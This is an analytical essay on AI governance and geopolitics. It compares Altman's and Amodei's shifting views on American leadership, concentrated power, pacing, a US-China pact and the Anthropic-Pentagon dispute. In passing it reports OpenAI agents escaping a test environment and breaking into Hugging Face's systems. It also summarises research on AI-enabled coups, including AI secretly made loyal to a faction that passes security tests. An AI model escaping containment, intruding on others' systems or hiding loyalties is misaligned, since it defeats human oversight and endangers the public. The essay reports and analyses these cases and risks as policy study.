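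He also used the race with China to argue against constraints on American companies. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and Lehane wanted the federal government to protect companies that joined a voluntary testing program from those bills. He argued that Chinese developers would ignore copyright, so the race would be "effectively over" if American companies could not train on copyrighted work. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Altman's many earlier pleas for regulation.

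In May, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries. The company offered to help governments build data centers in their own countries. It would also provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and raise a fund for start-ups with local money and its own. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, the data center project OpenAI had started in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI described this as an investment in continued American leadership. It planned ten projects initially. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that expansion abroad would help OpenAI's huge investments pay off.

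OpenAI said that the program would discourage the concentration of power, but it would spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to make it. A country with its own data center can keep its data at home and count on a supply of computing power, but it still depends on OpenAI for the model. The guiding principles in OpenAI's paper on security for the program include forming a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. OpenAI made a similar pitch to Europe in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), which compared a joint AI effort to the way Europe and the United States had built the world's financial system together.

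OpenAI gave users more control that August by releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which do not depend on its servers. In *Open weights and AI for all*, OpenAI said it wanted to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few" and that it was helping governments build on "US-led rails". Altman also gave a competitive reason, saying that without such a release the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*. In 2025, wide distribution was largely a way to maintain American leadership.

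### One company or country

Altman shifted his emphasis to the danger of concentrated AI power at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) quotes him as saying centralizing AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin". He thought early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be only a couple of years away. Because nobody could predict how its arrival would go, he wanted many people to have a stake in the outcome. Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026) reports that he also refused to accept "effective totalitarianism" in exchange for a cure for cancer.

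Altman still offered his audience two options. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can choose to either empower people or concentrate power." But in 2024 he had contrasted democratic governments with authoritarian ones, and now he contrasted power held by many with power held by few. An American company that controlled superintelligence alone could be consistent with his 2024 preference for democracies, but it would still concentrate power.

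The audience may explain part of the change. More than 100 million Indians use ChatGPT every week, and their government wants "sovereign AI", meaning AI the country builds and controls itself. A speech about American dominance would have been unpopular there. Altman also said AI urgently needed regulation, though RTHK's *ChatGPT head calls for urgent AI regulation* (2026) points out that a year earlier he had warned that tight rules could hold the United States back. But he was not just being polite to his hosts when he warned about a single country, because he repeated that warning to American audiences in September.

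### Open models and an emergency brake

By July 2026, Altman supported both wider access to AI and a way to slow its development. OpenAI signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an industry letter organized by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the same week, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. It asked Washington to create international tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Altman wanted the government, not any one company, to control these tools and decide when to use them.

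The two positions are hard to combine because a government can order a few companies with huge data centers to slow down, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Both policies can work only if open models remain much less capable than the most dangerous ones. OpenAI has kept its own frontier models closed, but it cannot make Chinese companies do the same.

In an August podcast, Altman said he worried both that a few companies or people would control AI and that AI would escape human control. He argued that people who were very frightened of the second danger might feel they had to protect the world and sacrifice a lot of freedom for safety, which could leave AI in the hands of a few. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, took his remark about frightened people as a probable reference to Amodei. Altman preferred that the public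 keep control, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* takes its title from his statement of this view.

### Slowing down and a pact with China

Loss of control became a more practical concern that month, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. OpenAI also said in its policy newsletter that it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs.

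On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any pause because China would not join. If the Chinese pulled ahead, he said, "nothing else matters". That is close to Altman's 2024 position, but Altman no longer used the race to argue against a pause. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that, in an interview three days after Bessent spoke, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. He did not think companies could push capabilities much further without getting better at monitoring their models and making them follow human intentions. He also expected the leading companies to agree on a joint plan.

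That weekend Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that competitive pressure on the United States, however great, did not excuse recklessness, as 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026) reported in Chinese. He accepted that a shift toward safety would have a cost, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought it worthwhile to keep people's confidence in American companies. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), OpenAI would also match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees.

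Altman went further on China in the same interview, saying that it and the United States could write a useful agreement on one page (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). It would set rules for developing and testing AI and for monitoring whether it remained under control. Both governments, or an international body, would then check that neither was breaking the rules or "running away" with too much power. In the weekend's posts, he listed loss of control and concentrated power as the two biggest risks (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). He gave a single country and a single laboratory as examples of who might gain too much power (Pace, 2026, *IA, l’allarme di Sam Altman*).

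Two weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said it would meet by November. A commitment to talk falls far short of a pact with inspections, but it shows that China was willing to discuss the subject.

In October, Altman described three possible ways of governing superintelligence to his staff, according to two people who knew what was said at the meeting. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) retells their account, which first appeared in The Information. Governments could create an agency like the IAEA, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop the rest. Altman preferred the first and opposed the last, but he also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while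 waiting for an agreement. His emphasis had shifted partly back to staying ahead, though this time the rivals he had in mind were American companies such as Anthropic.

### Is there really no third option?

The 2024 article combined the question of which countries lead in AI with the separate question of how widely they share it. Altman paired American leadership with wide sharing and authoritarian leadership with hoarding. But Chinese companies can also give their models away, as several have done, and an American company or the American government can keep the most powerful AI to itself. The leading country may also not be far enough ahead to dominate the others.

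Altman has since supported a 2026 proposal for shared control, which he said "should be easy to agree to". He had called for an agency like the IAEA before he wrote the article, and he mentioned it there as part of the democratic vision. The 2026 proposal differs because China would be a party to the agreement and would help oversee the United States. Neither of the two visions would win, so this is a third option in any ordinary sense.

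An agreement that nobody may train a dangerous system without certain tests could fit on a single page, but enforcing it would be harder. To check compliance, each side would have to let the other, or outsiders, learn what its biggest data centers were doing. Inspectors might find large data centers fairly easily, but they would also have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing without seeing every commercial and military secret.

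A merger of the leading laboratories could put the most advanced models under a neutral international organization. That would end the race between the companies, but it would also give that organization extraordinary power. Whether this would be better than an American lead depends on who could remove the organization's leaders and what those leaders could order the AI to do.

Altman's remarks in New Delhi are closest to plural control. *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* (Parekh, 2026) recommended a podcast in which Altman argued against having a single superintelligence. If many countries, companies and individuals had capable AI, none of them could easily dominate the rest. But each additional holder might also lose control of its AI or use it for an attack. Altman's answer is the emergency brake, though even in his plural future this gives the government that holds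 it power over everyone at the frontier.

The best defense of the original choice is that none of these arrangements existed in 2024. Some country was going to lead while diplomats tried to create them, and it would have a large say in their design. Altman had good reason to want that country to be a democracy. This argument supports keeping the United States from falling behind until there is an agreement, which is a much weaker claim than saying the world has only two possible futures.

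### Altman and Amodei compared

Both men started from the fear that an authoritarian country, above all China, would take the lead in AI. Amodei then ranked the dangers, putting democracies with strong AI industries second and AI companies fourth. Altman's 2026 warnings cover any person, company or country, and he does not rank them. Amodei mostly worries that a democracy will turn AI on its own citizens, while Altman's worry about one country "running away" concerns power over other countries. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold that kind of power.

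Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei wants the coalition to have predominance. Lehane asked for a stronger American lead without saying how large. By September 2026 Altman was saying that it would be a dangerous imbalance if either country got superintelligence first. A modest lead would fit this view, but seeking a decisive advantage would not. Altman and Amodei differ less on slowing down, since Amodei also called that month for an international pact.

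Altman and Amodei would both deny advanced chips to China. Amodei would share chips freely only within a coalition whose members adopt safeguards against repression at home, and he objects to treating AI as ordinary trade policy. OpenAI's 2025 plan was largely trade policy and would have admitted many countries based on a commitment. The companies also disagree about open models. Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not sign the July letter, and Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on distillation, but not a general ban.

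Amodei has proposed much more specific limits on democratic governments, such as the off switch for autonomous weapons. OpenAI's principle is broader because it also forbids coercing other states, but the company proposed no law or institution to enforce it. In 2026, Altman's main proposal for the American government was to give it a new power to slow down AI development. He trusts democratic processes to control that power, even though he fears people will give up too much freedom for safety.

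In 2024, Altman credited American companies with creating the country's lead in AI, and in 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. Amodei was quicker to describe AI companies, including his own, as a danger. The two now agree that no single company should dominate and that outsiders should be able to inspect their work. But neither wants his company to drop out of the race while others continue. Amodei argues that rivals would build powerful AI almost as quickly without Anthropic, and Altman has told his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind.

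## Whether one coalition's dominance is itself concentrated power

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to be dominant in powerful AI, and in 2024 Altman wanted something similar for the United States and its allies. This contradicts their warnings about concentrated power if they object to anyone having a decisive advantage, but not if they object only to power that nobody can check, because voters and courts can check democratic governments.

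However, those voters and courts are inside the coalition. Unchecked power is bad mainly for the people subject to it, so the coalition would have to be accountable to the people outside it whom it dominates.

Amodei and Anthropic have expressed both objections. In a statement about the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that authoritarian countries must not use AI "to establish global military dominance", which leaves open whether democracies may. In June 2026, Amodei worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wanted checks and balances on both.

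Amodei's January essay warns that other countries could hardly defend themselves if one country's military owned the whole "country of geniuses". This is the hardest passage to reconcile with the case for the coalition, because the reasoning applies even if that country is a democracy.

### Three people without a vote

Suppose the geniuses belong to a coalition of the United States, western Europe, Japan and South Korea. India, Brazil and China could defend themselves no better than if a dictatorship owned the same AI. But the coalition would probably have gentler intentions, and it could correct its mistakes more easily. Its newspapers could expose a government that bullied India, and its voters could remove that government, protections that a dictatorship lacks.

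These checks help foreigners only if enough of the coalition's own citizens care about them. Amodei cites the East India Company as a company that took on some of the powers of a state. The British government replaced it in 1858, and by 1928 nearly all British adults could vote. Britain still ruled India until 1947, and people in India had no vote for the British Parliament.

An Indian today is better protected, because India has nuclear weapons and a market that American AI companies want, and Amodei's plan would let it join the coalition if it met the standards. Brazil is also a democracy but has less to bargain with. The new American chip rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil. The rule may be a reasonable way to keep chips from reaching China, but Brazilian voters can't remove the officials who wrote it. If the coalition became dominant, it could make far more important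 decisions for Brazil, also without answering to Brazilian voters.

Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI and have no voice in what that government does. They have no vote in the coalition's countries either. The coalition might win them some freedom, but they would also be among the first to suffer if its efforts to contain their government led to war.

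Amodei's proposed safeguards mostly protect people inside the coalition. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but allow their use against foreign adversaries. He would also guarantee that any person or organization facing hostile government action, such as prosecution, has AI at least as capable as the government's. Applied to countries, that principle would require something like a balance of power, which the coalition is meant to prevent. There is good reason to treat an armed rival differently from a defendant in court, but that reason hardly applies to a country like Brazil. Amodei's proposed taboo on the worst uses of AI would protect foreigners too, but he does not say who would enforce it against the coalition.

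Robert Wright thinks the missing limit is international law. In February 2026, when Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, Wright wrote in Nonzero that none of the big AI companies had asked whether "all lawful uses" meant lawful under international law as well as American law. He would have accepted the Pentagon's wording if it had meant both. He pointed out that Anthropic had not objected to Claude's role in the American attack on Venezuela, an attack he considers plainly illegal.

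Even finding out how a government has used AI can be difficult. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, recalls that in June Amodei, who heads the company that makes Claude, said he had no idea whether the model had played a part in an attack that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If he does not know, an Iranian parent has little chance of finding out.

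### From a better model to military domination

A coalition with better AI would not automatically be able to dominate anyone. Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if its AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could not detect the attacks or recover from them, but a higher score on a leaderboard might not be a serious advantage. To turn a model into a drone force, a country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and a way to get the drones to the battlefield.

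*Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in Arena Magazine in January 2025, praises much of Amodei's 2024 essay but calls its plan for military superiority "woefully under-specified". It points out that the United States would have to build new kinds of weapons, and perhaps change how the Pentagon buys them. AI might suggest good reforms, but people have been suggesting them for decades, and the political will to adopt them is missing.

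In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of AI scientists and engineers would do decades of military research in a few years. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

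*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a tenfold speed-up in AI research, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. If American companies reached that speed seven months before Chinese ones, they would make 70 months of ordinary progress in that time. When the Chinese companies reached the same speed, they would be almost six years of ordinary progress behind, about twice the gap in Amodei's comparison with Marines and medieval swordsmen.

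This calculation covers research but not manufacturing. In 1991 the coalition already had its weapons and trained crews, whereas even a brilliant drone design still needs a factory, and China has more factories. Hacking doesn't need one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. One Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it.

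An American company had the model first and used it partly for defense. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, which makes the browser safer for people everywhere. Outsiders benefited from an American lead in this case, but they had no say in who got the model or what the recipients did with it.

Amodei's premise that a leader may become impossible to catch also makes his remedy, a lead for democracies, riskier. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. If such a speed-up makes a leader impossible to catch, a democratic coalition's lead would leave everyone else permanently at its mercy, just as a Chinese lead would.

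### Are autocracies more dangerous to other countries?

In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the writer Nathan Robinson questions whether China's repression at home makes it a threat abroad. He argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. He thinks the United States is far more aggressive than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threat to seize Greenland. Shultz similarly argues that only the United States currently relies on AI for military dominance.

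Robinson is right that a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad. But his comparison leaves out Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has threatened to take by force. Aschenbrenner includes Taiwan in his case against the Chinese Communist Party, though he admits he does not know the Party's intentions. Amodei's worry about repression spreading is also partly about China selling surveillance technology to other autocrats, which requires no conquest.

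The two countries' records are hard to compare because the United States has been much more powerful. China may have started fewer wars because it had fewer opportunities, so its record does not show that it could be trusted with a decisive advantage. The same reasoning counts against Amodei's ideal outcome, which he calls an "eternal 1991", because the wars after September 11 came when the United States was closest to having no military rival. If a democracy is more likely to start wars when it has no rivals, then dominance itself is part of the danger.

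### Why rivals might strike first

Even a coalition that would use its power well might cause a war by trying to get it. Wright thinks Amodei's strategy could get American data centers bombed, Taiwan invaded and the world "engulfed in a nuclear fireball". The word "entente" reminds Robinson of the alliances before the First World War, when a local conflict drew in one country after another. He also accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms to defend itself and others see a threat and arm in turn.

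Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI, describe how such a conflict might begin. In their account, if the United States came close to building superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project before it was finished. The Americans could use a superintelligence they controlled to force China to do whatever they wanted, and one they couldn't control might threaten everyone.

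They could start with spying, then secretly sabotage the project, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centers, and finally threaten other targets. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hiding a project would be difficult because an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build, giving a rival years to sabotage it.

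If both sides understand this, neither should dare to seek what the authors call a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so complete that even nuclear weapons would not protect its rivals. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They think it already exists but say governments must work to keep it stable. They argue that each side should make clear what would provoke an attack, build its data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that neither side bombs a data center that only runs chatbots.

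They argue mainly against a proposal by a US congressional advisory commission for a government project to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Amodei has not asked for such a project, and his coalition would contain several competing companies. But the authors also say that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", however it comes about. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants might well count as large.

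Whether a rival attacks depends on how likely it thinks defeat is, how bad defeat would be, and how much it would lose by attacking. Suppose Chinese leaders expect to be dominated if they are defeated, and count that as a loss of 100. An attack would have an even chance of preventing defeat, but they would lose 20 to retaliation. If they think the chance of defeat is 30%, an attack reduces their expected loss from defeat by 15, which is less than the 20 they would lose to retaliation, so they hold back. At 50%, it reduces that expected loss by 25, and they attack. Now suppose the coalition convinces them that it would leave them alone after winning, so they count defeat as a loss of only 40. Even at 50%, an attack would then reduce their expected loss from defeat by only 10, and they would hold back.

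The numbers are invented, but they show why the coalition's plans for its victory matter. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch attack. But he also expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes before anyone has won, and his offer would come only after much of that danger had passed.

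In its favorable scenario for 2028, Anthropic expects America's overwhelming AI advantage to be a powerful deterrent to aggression. Bauschard warns that China could see a growing American lead as a reason to act before it is too late. Both predictions could be right at different times. A rival has reason to act soon while the other country is pulling ahead, but attacking may be too dangerous once that country is far ahead.

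China might also misjudge how far the United States has got. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that governments will be very unsure when AI is close to giving someone a decisive advantage. Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, because it wrongly believes that American companies are close to that advantage.

Historical evidence is mixed on how likely such attacks are. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and China got the bomb in 1964. Cyber sabotage is far less drastic than a nuclear strike, so governments may be more willing to try it, but it may also achieve less.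 The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but did not end the program.

Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence add to the danger. If they are justified, a coalition with predominance could make China's and Russia's nuclear weapons useless, which would give both governments a strong reason to act first. If nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent, democracies would not need predominance to avoid being conquered. Amodei does not want to rely on deterrence, but the Chinese government could refuse to rely on it for the same reason.

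### The case for a balance of power

Democracies could try to stay ahead without trying to dominate. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Schmidt co-wrote that paper and, a few months later, the warning against a strategic monopoly. The two positions are consistent if the advantage stays small enough for rivals to tolerate.

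Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative a multipolar strategy. The major powers would deter one another from seeking a monopoly and try to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. Each would also strengthen itself, for example by making its own chips and drones. Bauschard wants something similar, with democracies strong enough to defend themselves and deter aggression.

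Under such a balance, no country could do whatever it liked to the others. If the United States and China could inspect each other's data centers, and disable them as a last resort, each would have a crude way to hold the other accountable. India might manage something similar, but Brazil could not threaten American data centers and would gain mainly from having a choice of two suppliers.

Amodei objects that a balance of power would leave people inside autocracies unprotected. This objection is strong because it is based on the interests of people outside the coalition. A Chinese dissident might reasonably prefer a dominant coalition of democracies to a stable balance that kept the Communist Party in power forever.

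But the dissident would have no more control over the coalition than over the Party. Amodei's reply gives dominance a good purpose, but that does not make the coalition accountable to the people it is supposed to help. The coalition would also have to use its power to change how China is governed, which is what Chinese leaders fear most. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would make them less likely to attack, but it would not help the dissident. The coalition cannot promise to leave the Party alone and also force it to stop repressing people, so it would have to give up part of Amodei's purpose or accept a greater risk of war.

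### Is there a better holder?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue that no neutral body is available to hold this power instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that stopping AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would collapse, because a country that cheated and gained a few months might win everything. He trusts democracies because he does not know what the right values are, and democracies can experiment and correct their mistakes.

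This is a strong answer if someone is bound to get a decisive advantage. A person can dislike all concentrated power and still consistently prefer that democracies have it. But the answer does not show that anyone must get such an advantage, and American companies have led for years without one. Aschenbrenner's reason for trusting democracies also supports having several independent powers, since a dominant coalition would have fewer rivals whose successes it could learn from.

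**The coalition's members could check one another.** Some would have leverage over Washington. ASML's chip-making machines come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips. If the American government abused its lead, these countries could threaten to withhold supplies.

Their influence might be weaker in practice. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, every company at the frontier is American. The Cairo Review says the United States dragged Japan and the Netherlands into its chip controls, and it predicts that American allies will know less and less about what the leading companies are building. Even if the members were equals, their vetoes would mainly protect themselves, while the objection is about their power over everyone else. A Brazilian would benefit only if some member was willing to defend Brazil's interests.

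**Outsiders could join.** This answers the objection more directly. If every member of Amodei's coalition had a real say over its most powerful AI, each new member would reduce the number of people subject to the coalition's power without a voice. "Chips for Peace", a similar proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, would have the United States and its allies use their lead to create rules against extreme risks and spread prosperity widely.

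Amodei would let coalition members keep authority over their own affairs, but he has not promised them a say in how the leading members use their AI or proposed a way for them to vote on it. He also wants staying outside the coalition to become less and less attractive, and a country that joins because it cannot get chips any other way has not chosen very freely. The coalition may also never grow as he hopes. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

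Jordan Ryan of the Toda Institute, a peace research organization, argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that countries outside the coalition should help write the rules from the beginning. Amodei's June essay, to which Ryan is replying, mentions developing countries only once, as possible recipients of benefits. Many of these countries have weak health systems and poor computer security, which leaves them especially exposed to engineered diseases and cyberattacks. Ryan also doubts that a closed coalition could verify safety everywhere it matters, since a dangerous project might be outside its borders. Nuclear-age treaties and inspections included rivals as well as friends.

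Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on ways to check frontier AI, with the most exposed countries central to setting the standards. A body broader than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body would not own the AI, so it would not need to be the neutral holder that Amodei and Aschenbrenner think is unavailable.

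Inspections would be hard to enforce. In 2001 the United States abandoned ten years of work on inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons. It could abandon AI inspections too, and a dominant coalition would be even harder to compel. Outsiders would have the best chance of getting inspections and voting rights before the coalition became dominant, while it still needed their chips, markets and support.

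Amodei has not offered China membership in the coalition. In his autumn essays, he calls for coordinating with Beijing on AI safety while keeping the chip controls. In the November essay, he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it gives China no say over how the coalition uses its AI.

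## Whether democratic governments can be trusted with the lead

If a coalition of democracies became dominant in AI, the courts, legislatures and voters of its member countries would have to restrain it, and Amodei's last premise is that they could. An early test of that premise came in 2026, when his company tried to limit how the American government could use Claude and the government blacklisted the company.

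### Amodei's rule for democracies

Amodei's rule is that democracies must not use AI in ways that make them more like autocracies. They can still build the same drones as China, but they would break the rule by using AI to control their own people as an autocrat would, for example by keeping a secret list of citizens who dislike the president.

Amodei applies the rule to the four tools he fears most. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because a democracy under attack may need both. He asks for great caution with these two, and perhaps oversight by a branch of government other than the executive.

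Many cases would be less clear. Suppose an American agency uses AI to read foreign spies' messages, and some of those spies write to Americans. To find out which of those Americans matter, the agency reads their messages too, and then their friends' messages. Each step has a defensive purpose, but the agency ends up watching much of the public. Amodei does not say who should decide where defense ends, and the agency has good reasons to keep expanding its surveillance.

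His comparison of democracies to an immune system fits this problem well. Doctors treat an autoimmune disease by restraining the immune system rather than removing it, because a patient without one would soon die of infections. An immune system also has to tell the body's own cells from invaders. Democracies make a similar distinction by keeping their soldiers and foreign intelligence services out of domestic affairs.

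### Too few fingers on the button

Amodei fears that a handful of people could command a drone army, a problem he describes as too few "fingers on the button". Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power by force has needed thousands of people to obey.

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded an enormous army, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, some tank crews changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei uses 1991 as shorthand for the victory of democracy, and that victory depended partly on soldiers who disobeyed orders.

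In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The people who build the AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist.

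A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be refused or exposed. If it needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a reporter, the chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance is about 90%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, when in fact each refusal or act of obedience encourages more of the same. But a plotter who needs only ten accomplices can also choose them far more carefully.

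Today's AI cannot replace an army, so this safeguard is still mostly in place. It will weaken as armed forces hand more of their work to machines. A large national lead would add to the danger. If the government also had exclusive use of its country's best AI, nobody at home or abroad would have comparable AI to resist a coup.

Davidson and his colleagues propose replacements for the lost safeguard. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, no matter who gave the order, and outsiders would audit it for secret loyalties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These proposals give AI companies an important role. A soldier can refuse an illegal order on the spot, but if machines do the soldier's job, the refusal has to come from the machine or from whoever decided in advance what it would do.

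### The Pentagon's demand

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out the history of the Pentagon dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers had. These terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

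These prohibitions existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, while discussing a wider rollout of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

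In a public statement on February 26, Amodei defended these two exceptions on different grounds. He objected to domestic mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

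By then Hegseth had given Amodei an ultimatum. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

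More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The company received its formal designation as a supply-chain risk on March 4. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

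### OpenAI's agreement

Late on February 27, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems, where Anthropic had until recently been the only frontier company. The terms allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it would keep its models on cloud servers instead of installing them in weapons, run its own safety filters, and have employees with security clearances oversee the models' use.

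The contract language OpenAI published limited autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen the limit without asking OpenAI. After criticism, Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement. Within days OpenAI added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including the use of personal data bought from companies for that purpose. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

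According to a leaked memo described in Lin's order, Amodei harshly criticized the original deal, telling Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". His criticism of the weapons clause had merit. The later ban on using bought data went further, because it covered the practice he had described as legal but dangerous.

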